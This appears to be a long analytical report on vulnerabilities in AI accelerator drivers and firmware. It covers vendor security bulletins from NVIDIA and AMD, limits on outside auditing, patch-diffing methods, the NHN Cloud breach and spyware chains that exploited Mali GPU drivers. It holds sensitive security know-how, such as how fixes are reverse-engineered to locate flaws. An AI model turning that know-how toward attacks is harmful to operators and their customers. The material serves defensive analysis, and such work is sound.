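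Gaudi had two earlier flaws. One was wrong file permissions in the installers, which Enginsight's *CVE-2024-45067* scores at 8.2. The other, described in Tenable's *CVE-2025-27249*, let a logged-in user exhaust a machine's resources. None of the three flaws is in the kernel driver or the firmware. Owners may also have to look in two places for a fix. Dell's *DSA-2025-417* (2025) lists two PowerEdge servers as affected by the resource flaw but sends customers to Intel for the software, because Dell does not supply it.

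Huawei sells its Ascend chips mostly in China. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips could break US export rules, which gives American researchers a reason to avoid them. The best-documented flaws in Huawei's AI hardware are in its phones. TASZK Labs, a security research group, published five flaws from 2021 in the kernel driver for Huawei's phone NPU. In one, the driver and the calling program shared memory that held kernel data, including pointers the kernel later followed. By changing the pointers, a program could read and write kernel memory. In another, the driver used an unchecked number from the program to choose which function to call.

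Huawei's security policy let only one system process, hiaiserver, open the NPU's device file, so an attacker would have had to take over that process first. Ascend servers use the same file name, /dev/davinci0, and both chips share Huawei's Da Vinci design, so the server driver may contain related code. TASZK's advisories cover only the phones.

Google's Pixel phones contain a small relative of the TPU called the EdgeTPU. In June 2026, Google (2026) listed three EdgeTPU flaws that allowed privilege escalation, one of them rated critical. It withheld the technical details of all three and said that fixes for such flaws generally come in binary drivers. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0150* (2026) reports that one of the three flaws is an integer overflow in the firmware's handler for the ExecuteGraph command, which could cause a write outside the intended memory. An attacker needs root on the phone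 to exploit this flaw.

NPUs in laptops have similar problems. In an advisory dated 10 February, Intel (2026) described flaws in its NPU drivers, including a faulty firmware check that a user could exploit to disrupt service.

### What stops outsiders from testing

A customer who rents a TPU or a Trainium chip can send unexpected requests to its driver, but cannot read the chip's flash memory, attach measuring equipment or load altered firmware. The provider also controls the settings, which limited the GPUThor team's tests of error correction. Aggressive tests are also risky, since a crash may affect other customers and the provider may close the tester's account.

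Owning the device makes testing much easier. Google Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used products, described a flaw in the driver for the Pixel 10's video processor. Five lines of code were enough to read and write kernel memory, and the full exploit took less than a day to write. Google patched the flaw 71 days after the report, the first time an Android driver bug reported by this researcher had been fixed within 90 days.

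Even an owner may not be able to look inside the chip. Modern GPUs have several layers of dense packaging, and Gu and colleagues note that trying to tap the connections is likely to destroy the silicon. The packaging protects customers' data from thieves, but it also prevents university laboratories from examining the chip.

#### Missing documentation

An instruction set is the list of binary commands that a processor can execute. Intel publishes the instructions for AMX, a matrix unit in its recent Xeon server CPUs. In *GATEBLEED* (2025), researchers used this documentation to time the instructions and found that an AMX operation's speed depends on how recently the unit was used. They traced this timing difference to power gating, which switches off idle circuits to save energy, and exploited the difference to attack AI programs.

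Someone testing a TPU or Trainium chip has less information to start from. *Axon* (2026) explains that customers write programs for these chips in Python-based languages, Pallas for the TPU and NKI for Trainium. The makers' compilers then turn the programs into binary commands whose format the makers do not fully document.

On Trainium 3, some of those commands go to a group of eight general-purpose cores called the GPSIMD engine. According to *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026), firmware on these cores carries out the engine's instructions in software, and each core has its own DMA channel. The researchers wanted to add their own operations but found no official way to connect them to NKI. An auditor would want to examine this firmware because it handles work from customers' programs and can move data.

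Researchers can sometimes find the missing documentation elsewhere. TASZK Labs also examined the code that starts Huawei's phones and recognised the USB controller as a design from the chip company Synopsys. The public Linux source contains a driver for that design, which gave TASZK the register layout. TASZK found a buffer overflow in the USB code. A custom matrix engine usually has no public driver for a similar part, so auditors have to work out its registers by experiment.

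#### Signed and encrypted firmware

Signing and encryption hinder auditors in different ways. Anyone who has a copy of signed firmware and knows the processor's instruction set can read its machine code. But the chip won't run an altered copy, so an auditor can't add the memory checkers that make fuzzing effective. An auditor can't read encrypted firmware without a key, which normally stays inside the chip. Signing has a clear security benefit, while encryption mainly keeps the code secret. The provider installs the firmware on a rented chip, so the customer may never have a copy, whether signed or encrypted.

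#### Contracts and confidentiality

The standard terms of Google Cloud and AWS forbid customers from reverse-engineering the services, except where the law overrides the ban. US copyright law has an exemption for good-faith security research, which lets researchers bypass software locks on a device they have lawfully acquired, or on someone else's machine with the owner's permission. The second case seems to fit a rented chip better, which would let the provider refuse permission. The exemption also covers only copyright law, so it does not override the contract terms.

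Large customers sometimes receive documents or early hardware under confidentiality agreements. Their engineers can usually report flaws to the maker but may not be free to publish them. Ghoshal noted that when Google said it had begun delivering TPUs to customers' sites, it did not name the customers or disclose the terms. Other researchers therefore do not know who has the chips or what those customers may say about them.

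#### Fixes that leave no record

A cloud provider can fix a flaw on its own machines without telling anyone, because customers have nothing to install. Google Cloud now assigns CVE numbers to critical flaws of this kind and tags them "exclusively-hosted-service", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. The policy does not cover less serious flaws, though Google may still announce them. For example, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) for July describe a missing permission check in BigQuery and two other services that Google had already fixed for everyone. Customers cannot count the flaws that a provider fixed without a bulletin.

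Fixing flaws silently should become harder as Google and Amazon sell chips to other companies' data centres. Unless the sellers keep managing the hardware remotely, the buyers will have to install updates themselves and will want to know why each one is needed.

### Why a short list of flaws proves little

A flaw enters the public record only if someone looks for it, finds it and publishes it. Suppose two chips have 100 flaws each. If people find 40% of the flaws in the first chip and publish all of them, the record contains 40. If they find 5% of the flaws in the second and publish half of those, the record contains two or three. The first chip then looks about 16 times worse, although both have the same number of flaws.

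Google's chips show a similar contrast. A single monthly bulletin listed three flaws in the EdgeTPU, while the data-centre TPU has no widely known flaws. The two chips differ in design and software, so flaws in one do not predict flaws in the other. But phone owners can examine the EdgeTPU, and Google has to send them updates. Neither was true of the data-centre TPU before 2026. Huawei's record also depends on who happened to look, since one small group found all five NPU flaws.

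A short CVE record may still partly reflect better security. Giving each customer whole chips through a virtual machine exposes less shared software than running many containers on one GPU driver. Google and Amazon also have strong internal security teams, which may find flaws before anyone else. A low CVE count could result from these advantages or from a lack of outside testing, so it is a poor way to compare an NVIDIA GPU with a TPU.

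### The dispute over openness

People who want vendors to publish driver code and hardware documents argue that more readers will find more errors and that customers can check vendors' claims themselves. Opponents reply that attackers can read the same material and that publishing it reveals trade secrets to competitors. The two sides disagree largely about how much secrecy slows attackers compared with how much it slows honest researchers.

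NVIDIA has published its Linux kernel modules, and the header files helped Quarkslab find two flaws, which NVIDIA then fixed. NVIDIA kept the firmware closed, and auditors have learned much less about it.

Opponents of open code can point out that Quarkslab used the same knowledge to write a working exploit, and that a published fix shows attackers where the old flaw was. But closed code offers only limited protection against this, because attackers can compare a program before and after an update. LevelBlue did so with NVIDIA's Windows driver in 2026. There is also no good comparison of the periods before and after NVIDIA opened the modules, because interest in GPU security grew sharply in the years that followed.

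#### A reverse-engineered NVIDIA driver

In late November 2026 the AI developer Eric Hartford released nvdriver, an unofficial replacement for nvidia.ko, NVIDIA's main Linux kernel module. Hartford produced it with AI-assisted reverse engineering and wrote most of it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors (Linuxiac, *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support*, 2026). The work began with a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA's open modules do not support (SecurityDog, *NVDRIVER will Nvidias GPU-Sperren knacken und taktet die V100 höher*, 2026). Hartford wanted to remove what the project calls artificial software locks, such as NVIDIA's block on direct transfers between consumer cards.

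The project weakens the argument for secrecy. If one developer with AI tools can learn enough about a largely closed driver to replace part of it, a well-funded attacker can probably do the same and has no reason to publish the result. Licence terms deter honest researchers more than criminals, so secrecy may now hinder defenders more than attackers. The locks also suggest that NVIDIA keeps some code closed to separate its cheap products from its expensive ones, which is a legitimate commercial interest but has little to do with security.

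But nvdriver is only a partial test. NVIDIA's open and proprietary modules share source code, so much of what Hartford needed may already have been public. The project still relies on NVIDIA's closed user-space libraries, and the V100 predates the GSP, so the card's driver does work that signed firmware does on newer cards. In its first days, the project made memory faster and removed some restrictions, but it led to no reported security flaws.

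Because nvdriver's source was public, a reviewer could check its claims within days. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?* concluded that the V100 speed-up came from running the memory above its normal speed by default, and that the project had verified only V100 cards. SecurityDog reported that the memory clock rose 26%, from 877.5 to 1,107 MHz, and mentioned a user whose card had hung at the higher speed.

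Operators have reason to be careful about installing nvdriver on a shared server, because it runs with full kernel privileges and NVIDIA's security bulletins do not cover it. Writing a driver in Rust does not prevent missing permission checks, and some of nvdriver's memory-management code was still in C when version 0.2 came out on 1 December. Its direct transfers between cards may also bypass the IOMMU on some machines.

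On this evidence, publishing the source code of kernel drivers seems to do more good than harm. The case for publishing firmware is less clear, because no major accelerator vendor has done it on a scale that would allow a comparison. One compromise is to let an independent laboratory read the source code under a confidentiality agreement and publish a summary of its findings. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs such a scheme. Its value depends on how much of the code the laboratory sees and how many of its findings the vendor lets it publish.

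### China's allegation about the H20

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, put there on purpose. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who, it said, had described tracking and remote shutdown in NVIDIA's chips as mature technology. It published no technical evidence.

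NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial and added that the chips have no kill switches or spyware. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a vulnerability, because hackers could learn to use it.

A laboratory with an H20 could check part of this. A GPU normally reaches the internet through its host server, so researchers could record the server's network traffic and look for messages they cannot explain. They could also read NVIDIA's published kernel modules. Neither would rule out a firmware or circuit function that stays dormant until it receives a particular command. Attestation would not help much either, because it compares the firmware with reference values from NVIDIA, the company under suspicion.

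Finding a flaw would not necessarily have proved the allegation, since a missing check looks the same whether a programmer forgot it or left it out deliberately. A working demonstration of remote control would have been strong evidence. NVIDIA could not prove its denial with any single test, and outsiders without the firmware source or the chip's design files could not run a complete test.

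## What vendors' security bulletins record and leave out

Most operators learn about flaws in closed drivers and firmware from the vendor's security bulletins. A bulletin usually contains enough information to choose the right update, but often too little to judge how urgent it is.

### NVIDIA's GPU driver bulletins in 2026

NVIDIA published GPU driver bulletins in January, May, September and December 2026.

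| Date | NVIDIA's number | Flaws | Notable entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 5747 | 5 | Use-after-free in the Virtual GPU Manager |
| 19 May | 5821 | 14 or 15 | CVE-2026-24187, a use-after-free scored 8.8 |
| 30 September | 5861 | 114 | CVE-2026-47574, in the Virtual GPU Manager for Linux, scored 9.9 |
| 7 December | 5950 | 1 | CVE-2026-65152, a faulty permission check scored 8.8 |

The five flaws NVIDIA listed in January all have CVE-2025 numbers. The year in a CVE number is normally the year the vendor reserved it, so a search for CVE-2026 numbers would miss the whole bulletin. A null-pointer flaw in NVIDIA's audio driver for Windows could at worst disrupt service. It counts the same in the total as the flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager, which a malicious guest might use to run code outside its own virtual machine.

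TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 NVIDIA driver flaws for May, while Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counts 15. Cybersecurity Help rated all 15 low severity, probably because an attacker needs local access, but NVIDIA rated most of them high.

Of the 98 driver flaws in September's bulletin, 63 were rated high and 35 medium, according to Security NEXT. HardverFokusz.hu gives totals of 76 high and 37 medium for the whole bulletin, so the 16 flaws in the vGPU software must have been one critical, 13 high and two medium. The critical one, CVE-2026-47574, scored 9.9, which is unusual for a flaw of this kind. Under CVSS 3.1, which NVIDIA used in May and December, a flaw that can be exploited only from the machine itself cannot score above 9.3. If NVIDIA used the same version here, it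 must have considered the flaw exploitable over a network. The score alone does not show what network access an attacker needs, or whether renting a virtual machine on the server is enough.

The September total was seven or eight times the May total, and neither outlet gives a reason for the jump. AI-assisted auditing is an obvious guess, but NVIDIA may also have saved up several months of fixes, or started to give separate numbers to bugs that it would once have grouped together. NVIDIA was also under some pressure that month. *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day* (Paganini, 2026) reported on 7 September that someone calling themselves Chaotic Eclipse had released exploit code for an NVIDIA flaw that had no fix. It is unclear whether one of the 114 entries covers that flaw.

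Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing, reported the December flaw, according to Schock. The bulletin lists fixed Linux drivers for NVIDIA's RTX, Quadro and Tesla cards, and for guests that use vGPU. On the newest branch, R620, the fix is in version 620.73.04 for most cards but in 620.70.10 for Tesla cards. An inventory tool that required 620.73.04 on every machine would report a Tesla server updated to 620.70.10 as vulnerable, and one that required only 620.70.10 could pass an RTX workstation that still had the flaw.

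The December table lists no GeForce cards, so their owners can't tell from it whether NVIDIA found them unaffected or left them out. This ambiguity will matter more as cards age. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations now receive only security updates, which NVIDIA plans to continue through 2028. After that, a bulletin that doesn't list a Volta card such as the V100 will be poor evidence that the card is safe.

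NVIDIA announced that from 1 October 2026 it would publish security bulletins only on GitHub, in formats that include CSAF, a standard machine-readable format. The notice is confusing because NVIDIA also promised in it that its website would continue to carry every bulletin in parallel.

### What one entry contains

CVE-2026-24190 is the missing permission check that NVIDIA fixed in May. NVIDIA wrote the CVE record, MITRE publishes it, and CISA added its own assessment.

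| What an operator might ask | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Where is the flaw? | The driver's kernel-mode layer, on Windows and Linux |
| What kind of error is it? | Missing authorisation |
| What could an attacker do? | Disrupt service, gain privileges, read or alter data, run code |
| How severe is it? | 7.8; an ordinary local account is enough |
| Which version fixes it? | A version number for each of 17 combinations of card family, system and driver branch |
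| Which driver function is at fault? | Nothing |
| Can a program in a container reach it? | Nothing |
| When did NVIDIA learn of it? | Nothing |
| Who found it? | "Unknown" |
| Has anyone exploited it? | "None", entered by CISA on the day of publication |

NVIDIA lists the same five effects for the December flaw and for January's flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager, so the list is less helpful than it seems. The attacker can reach what the record calls "GPU resources", which could mean another user's memory or a hardware setting. The record does not identify the faulty ioctl, so someone who runs containers in gVisor cannot tell from it whether the sandbox allows that ioctl, and the only safe assumption is that the sandbox offers no protection.

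A firm whose GPUs run in servers at a financial-sector customer's site ran into a similar gap and wrote to NVIDIA's developer forum, in a post titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*. It asked whether the servers, which had no connection to any outside network, still needed the May update, given that an attacker had to be on the machine already. Dell, which made the servers, had referred the firm to NVIDIA, but the firm had no NVIDIA support licence. Isolation generally reduces the risk from such a flaw but does not remove it, because an employee with an ordinary account could still exploit it, as could malicious code in a software package or container image that someone brought in. How much that matters depends on who uses the servers, which NVIDIA cannot know. But the bulletin could have described the access an attacker needs in more detail than the word "local".

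The error in the finder entry is harmless because NVIDIA credits the two researchers from Seoul National University on a separate page. The missing report date matters more, because without it outsiders can't measure how long NVIDIA took to fix the flaw. NVIDIA reserved the CVE number on 21 January 2026, but vendors often reserve numbers in blocks before they have flaws to assign them to, so that date doesn't show when the flaw was reported. Outsiders know that the Quarkslab flaws took 113 days only because Quarkslab published its correspondence.

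CISA's "none" means CISA knew of no exploitation when it made the entry. The entry can become more accurate only if victims identify the flaws that intruders used. NHN Cloud has not disclosed which NVIDIA flaws its intruders exploited, according to ThreatRoundup, so no CVE record can yet reflect that breach.

Vendors have a reason to write short entries, because naming the function and the missing check would help attackers before most operators had installed the update. Short entries give less protection when attackers can easily get the same information elsewhere.

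### From driver release to CVE record in May 2026

NVIDIA released the fix for CVE-2026-24190 for GeForce cards on Windows three weeks before it announced the flaw. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* dates the fixed driver, version 596.36, to 28 April. Vulners dates the bulletin to 19 May, and the CVE record appeared on 26 May. The bulletin may have gone up slightly before 19 May, because OSG (2026) used the date 18 May in the number of its own warning about the flaws.

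Anyone who installs every new driver had the fix in April. Managers of production servers tend to be more cautious because a new driver can break working software, and before the bulletin they had no security reason to take that risk. An organisation whose scanner relies on CVE records would have had to wait another week. That last delay was avoidable, because the record for one of January's flaws, CVE-2025-33218, appeared on the same day as the bulletin (GCVE, 2026).

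OSG considered the Linux flaws the most relevant to its members, who run research clusters. The Linux driver versions that fix CVE-2026-24190 are 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01, including for data-centre Tesla cards. The CVE record does not list their release dates. The April date applies to the GeForce driver for Windows, so cluster managers would have to look up the release date for their own driver branch to learn how long its fix had been public.

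NVIDIA may have held back the bulletin until every branch had a fix. This would be reasonable, because an earlier announcement would have exposed users of branches that were still unpatched. But the delay protects those users only if nobody finds the flaw by examining a branch that is already fixed.

### Patch comparison

Anyone with the last flawed version of a driver and the first fixed one can look for the flaw by comparing them. A program matches functions in the two files by structure and scores each pair's similarity. The analyst sets aside the identical pairs and runs the rest through a decompiler, which turns machine code into something close to readable source code. If the new version of a function checks a length that the old version didn't check, the old version probably had a flaw there.

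LevelBlue's *Reversing NVIDIA's CVE-2026-24190* applies this method to two Windows drivers from the same branch: 596.21, which NVIDIA compiled on 16 April, and 596.36. The short interval between them means fewer unrelated changes to rule out. LevelBlue researcher Alon Bancic examined 35 functions and counted 19 security fixes, although the article's table accounts for only 18.

The clearest fix involves a lock, which stops two threads from changing shared data at the same time. In the older driver, one function took a lock but returned without releasing it if the request was malformed. Any other thread that needed the same data could then wait forever, so a program might freeze the driver by deliberately sending malformed requests. The newer driver releases the lock before the function returns. Bancic matched this change to another May flaw, CVE-2026-24182.

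A group of 14 ioctl handlers is harder to interpret. In the newer driver, each first checks that the request contains a fixed number. LevelBlue calls this number a token that authenticates the request. That seems wrong, because anyone can download the driver, find the number and include it in a hostile request. The check may only confirm that the request has the expected format or version.

LevelBlue also inferred which CVE number each change belongs to. It assigns the 14 handlers, a collision between two stored pointers and a weak check on an object's state to CVE-2026-24190. NVIDIA's record describes that flaw as missing authorisation, which doesn't obviously cover the pointer collision or the weak state check. The same driver also fixed more than a dozen other flaws. LevelBlue worked only from the code and did not demonstrate an attack on a running machine.

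However, an attacker can start from a short list of changed functions without knowing the right CVE number, and LevelBlue produced such a list with widely available tools. Comparing versions is even easier for NVIDIA's open Linux modules, because NVIDIA publishes their source with each release. NVIDIA's brief entries therefore probably slow skilled attackers by days at most, while operators who lack the time or skill to compare drivers never get the missing details. Defenders can also compare patches, as Quarkslab did when it checked NVIDIA's fix for the flaws it had reported.

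### AMD's bulletin of May 2026

AMD (2026) published a graphics bulletin, AMD-SB-6027, on 12 May, a week before NVIDIA's. It covers 21 flaws in graphics cards, data-centre accelerators and some processors, and is more informative than NVIDIA's entries. One description names the ioctl handler that could write out of bounds. The bulletin also gives release dates for most fixes, product by product, and identifies who found each flaw. AMD's own staff found 16 of the 21.

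A vendor may release a fix long before it explains the flaw. CVE-2024-36323 is a failure to separate the registers of the JPEG units on AMD's Instinct MI300 series of AI chips. A malicious virtual machine could read and change data in another customer's virtual machine. AMD fixed this in version 6.3 of ROCm, its software for GPU computing, on 4 December 2024, more than 17 months before the bulletin. AMD may have been waiting for fixes to other flaws in the same bulletin, the last of which came out in March 2026. But every product listed for this flaw already had its fix in 2024. AMD may have warned large cloud providers privately. A smaller operator who had stayed on an older version of ROCm would have learned from the bulletin that its customers had been exposed to one another all that time.

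Two of the flaws have CVE numbers from 2021. For one of them, CVE-2021-46747, AMD released a fix for the Radeon PRO V620 in March 2023 and for several workstation cards only in November 2025. The year in a CVE number does not always show when AMD learned of a flaw. AMD released its first fix for CVE-2025-54511 in June 2022, about three years before the year in the number. Fix dates are better evidence of when a vendor knew about a flaw, but AMD's also need checking. The bulletin dates ROCm 6.3 to January 2024 for some accelerators and to December 2024 for others, and one of these dates is presumably a typing error.

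The bulletin also omits some information. For the Radeon PRO V series, AMD doesn't list which versions contain fixes and tells customers to contact their AMD representative. Two of the 21 flaws, CVE-2024-36334 and CVE-2025-0040, appear in none of the product tables. AMD plans no fix for another, a minor flaw in the MI300 series, because the faulty firmware is locked into the chip at the factory. AMD says this firmware holds no GPU data that an attacker could expose.

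AMD's scores are not directly comparable with NVIDIA's, because AMD used CVSS version 4.0 and NVIDIA used 3.1. AMD's flawed ioctl handler scores 8.5 and NVIDIA's CVE-2026-24190 scores 7.8, although they have equivalent ratings for the access an attacker needs and the damage that could follow. An organisation with a rule to fix everything above 8 within a week would apply that deadline only to AMD's flaw.

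### Who writes and checks the records

AMD and NVIDIA issue the CVE records for their own products. A vendor knows its code best and can publish the record together with the fix. But it also has an interest in how serious the flaw looks, and it decides whether several bugs share one CVE number and how much to reveal about them.

Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, traditionally provided a second opinion by adding their own severity scores and lists of affected products. Since early 2024 they have not kept up with the number of new records, and some records contain only what the vendor wrote.

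When NIST's analysts check NVIDIA's scores, they often disagree on details. A CVSS 3.1 score has eight components, such as how the attacker gets in and what privileges the attacker needs. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 07/17/2026* (2026) shows that NIST and NVIDIA agreed on 248 of 320 components across 40 records, or 77.5%. This put NVIDIA in the middle of NVD's three grades, the top one of which requires 95%.

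NIST may score a flaw higher than NVIDIA does because it lacks information, not because NVIDIA scored the flaw too low. For CVE-2025-33179, NVIDIA assumed an attacker on a neighbouring network, while NIST assumed one anywhere on the internet, citing a lack of information. An analyst who cannot tell from a description how an attack works has to assume the worst case, so a brief record can get a higher score than a fuller one would.

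The GCVE database also grades the organisations that issue records. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23276* (2025) shows a C for NVIDIA, or 65 out of 100, based on 326 records over 180 days. The grade applies to NVIDIA's records, not to the security of its products.

Records can also change after they have been analyzed. NVD's record for *CVE-2023-0184*, a flaw in the kernel-mode layer of NVIDIA's driver, carries a warning that it changed after NVD's analysis and that the analysis may need correcting. An operator who copied the details into an inventory when the record was new may now have outdated information.

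### What counts of flaws can measure

The number of published NVIDIA flaws has grown quickly. stack.watch, a website that sorts NVD's data by vendor, counted 34 in 2024, 174 in 2025 and 418 by mid-November 2026. The average severity score rose from 6.7 in 2025 to 7.3 in 2026.

Much of this growth has nothing to do with drivers. None of the 50 newest flaws on the site's list, dated 13 October to 17 November, was in a GPU driver or firmware. Thirteen were in OpenShell, a program for running software in sandboxes, and were all published on the same day. Eight were in Slurm, a widely used program that assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster. NVIDIA acquired Slurm's developer in December 2025, so Slurm flaws now count toward NVIDIA's total even if the faulty code is many years old. *Adobe and Nvidia Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a batch of NVIDIA advisories in August,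 some for critical flaws, so autumn was not the only busy period.

Counts for individual products can be badly wrong. The site lists one flaw for the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, but Wiz's research and Red Hat's records alone cover four. The site warns that flaws may appear under another product's name. A correctly sorted list would still undercount bugs that share a CVE number, as two of the bugs in *Moneta* do.

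A count of flaws measures how much a vendor has disclosed, and operators can expect more bulletins to read when it rises suddenly. It is a poor guide to the work of updating, because one driver can fix a hundred flaws. Installing September's driver took about as much effort as installing December's, which fixed one. The count is an even worse guide to danger. The September bulletin would have been just as urgent for a vGPU operator if it had contained only CVE-2026-47574, and attackers may never exploit most of the other 113 flaws. Comparing vendors by their totals would also penalise AMD for publishing the 16 flaws that its own staff found, which it could have fixed without telling anyone.

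## Break-ins through accelerator drivers

On 6 December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud told customers that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to break into its data centre in Gwangju. Until then, most public evidence of attackers using accelerator drivers had come from phones, where spyware vendors have exploited the drivers for Arm's Mali and Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs.

### The NHN Cloud breach

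NHN Cloud has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea, the online retailer Coupang and several government bodies, according to Nexo Causal's *NHN Cloud confirma invasão de hipervisor na Coreia do Sul* (2026). Its Gwangju site houses the National AI Data Center, which opened in October 2023 and runs AI workloads for about 200 institutions and companies. NHN Cloud added NVIDIA B300 GPUs there in August, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). The site also has older H100 GPUs and Korean-made NPUs, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Securing GPUs to Operations... A Platform for Enhanced Efficiency*. The B300s and H100s may run different driver versions, so outsiders can't tell from the hardware which driver the attackers exploited.

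NHN Cloud logged the first intrusion attempt at about 5:25 a.m. on Sunday 29 November. It confirmed the breach on 5 December and published its notice the next day, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*. The company said the attackers had entered containers through the driver flaws and that it had found malware on hypervisors. It also found records of some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor communicating with outside addresses.

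In response, NHN Cloud blocked two addresses, isolated the machines the attackers had used and revoked privileges that it believed had leaked. It also shut down the programming interface (API) of a management tool that the attackers had compromised. According to KBY Technologies, NHN Cloud applied security patches too but did not say which ones. NHN Cloud reported the breach to the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), began notifying affected customers individually and opened a channel for compensation claims. By 9 a.m. on 7 December, it had restored API access in all its regions.

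| Question | What NHN Cloud stated | What remained unknown in early December |
|---|---|---|
| How did the attackers get in? | Through flaws in some NVIDIA GPU drivers | The CVE numbers, the driver version and the access the attackers needed |
| How far did they get? | Into containers and hypervisors | The route from one to the other |
| When did they get in? | The first logged attempt was on 29 November | When an attempt succeeded |
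| Whom did the breach affect? | Some customers' virtual servers | The number of customers and servers |
| What did they take? | No confirmed leak of personal information | Whether they copied anything else |

Press reports disagree on whether data was exposed or stolen. Service content on the affected servers was at risk of exposure, according to the Chinese report *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (东方财富网, 2026). Faisal writes that this content "had been exposed". The headline version of *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026) quotes the company as saying that no data was stolen. That goes further than NHN Cloud's statement about personal information. Model weights and most training code are not personal information, so that statement could be true even if an AI company with servers in Gwangju lost its most valuable files. But traffic to an outside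 address does not prove theft, since malware also contacts its operators to receive commands.

The cause is also unclear. Spider's Web's *Wielki włam hakerów do państwowego centrum. Tak się kończy brak aktualizacji sterowników* (2026) blames missed driver updates in its headline, but NHN Cloud has not said that its drivers were out of date. If the attackers used a flaw that NVIDIA had not yet fixed, updating the drivers would not have kept them out.

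Several outlets mention five high-severity driver flaws that NVIDIA disclosed on 30 September. Antipov (2026), in *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи*, points out that these are a small selection from a bulletin of 114 flaws and that no link between any of them and the attack has been established. NVIDIA's next driver bulletin came out on 7 December, the day after NHN Cloud's notice, but the timing alone is no reason to connect the two. KBY Technologies adds that NHN Cloud blamed a GPU driver and not the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, so the toolkit flaws that Wiz found do not explain the attack either.

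Two other incidents happened in the same week. On 4 December NHN Cloud reported a denial-of-service attack on its Pyeongchon region, which it has not linked to the breach, according to ThreatRoundup. NHN テコラス, a Japanese company in the same group, found signs of an intruder on a management server beginning on 6 December, according to its notice *弊社サーバーへの不正アクセスに関するお知らせ* (2026). The notice doesn't mention Gwangju or GPUs.

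### How the attackers may have reached the hypervisors

According to the published accounts, the attackers used the driver flaw to get into a container. This is unusual, because an attacker normally starts in a container with GPU access and uses such a flaw to get out. The attackers may have rented a container or taken over a customer's account, then used the driver to reach someone else's containers. That would fit the Chinese report, which describes the environment they entered as internal. NHN Cloud may also have left out an earlier step, such as an attack on a web service running in the container.

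The next step depends on how NHN Cloud arranged its servers. Many Linux servers use a hypervisor called KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. If containers and virtual machines ran on the same host, a single flaw in the host's GPU driver could have given the attackers control of both. If the containers ran inside virtual machines that each had a whole GPU, the attackers would have needed another way to reach the hypervisor. KBY Technologies considers the shared kernel a plausible route but stresses that nothing published confirms it.

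NHN Cloud shut down a management tool's API and revoked leaked privileges, which suggests another possibility. Such a tool can often send commands to many hypervisors at once, so an attacker who found its credentials in a container could install malware on those hypervisors as an administrator would, without breaking the isolation between containers and hosts. But a provider would probably respond this way to any serious breach, and the attackers might have compromised the tool only after they controlled a hypervisor.

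Other providers need to know which of these happened. If one driver flaw was enough, they should update drivers quickly and stop running different customers' containers on one kernel. If the attackers relied on stolen credentials, an updated driver would still have blocked the first step, but the wider damage came from the management tool's permissions.

### Exploited GPU drivers in phones

The record of break-ins through GPU drivers on phones is longer and much more detailed. Nearly every Android app draws on the screen, so the system lets ordinary apps use the GPU driver. An attacker who has taken over one app can look for a driver flaw that gives control of the whole phone. Mali and Adreno GPUs are in phones from many manufacturers, so an exploit for either driver is worth developing.

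In March 2023 Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks spyware vendors and government-backed hackers, described two attacks that used Mali flaws. In the attack it discovered in November 2022, people in Italy, Malaysia and Kazakhstan received text messages with links. On Android phones with an Arm GPU, opening the link set off three exploits in turn:

1. A flaw in the Chrome browser let the attackers run code inside it.
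2. Another Chrome flaw let that code out of the browser's sandbox.
3. CVE-2022-38181, a flaw in the Mali driver, raised its privileges on the phone.

Arm had fixed the driver flaw in August, but several phone makers had not yet passed the fix on.

The other attack, discovered in December 2022, targeted people in the United Arab Emirates through Samsung's browser. It also began with two browser flaws. A Mali flaw, CVE-2022-22706, then gave the attackers the rights of Android's system user, which let them reach a race condition in the Linux kernel's sound code. The race gave them read and write access to kernel memory. They installed spyware that could collect data from chat and browser apps. Google traced the page behind the link to tools from Variston, a Spanish spyware vendor.

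A security bulletin would class both Mali flaws as local because an attacker has to run code on the phone first, yet the victims only had to open a link. An operator who gives a flaw low priority because it is local assumes that no other flaw will let an attacker run code on the machine.

The chain can be shorter in a cloud. The phone attackers needed two browser flaws before their program could attack the driver, while someone who rents a container with a GPU can attack it from the start.

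Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs have a similar record, with fewer public details. In June 2025 Qualcomm, citing Google's Threat Analysis Group, said that three Adreno flaws might be "under limited, targeted exploitation". Two let the GPU run unauthorized commands. The third was a use-after-free that attackers could reach through Chrome. Qualcomm did not name the attackers or the victims.

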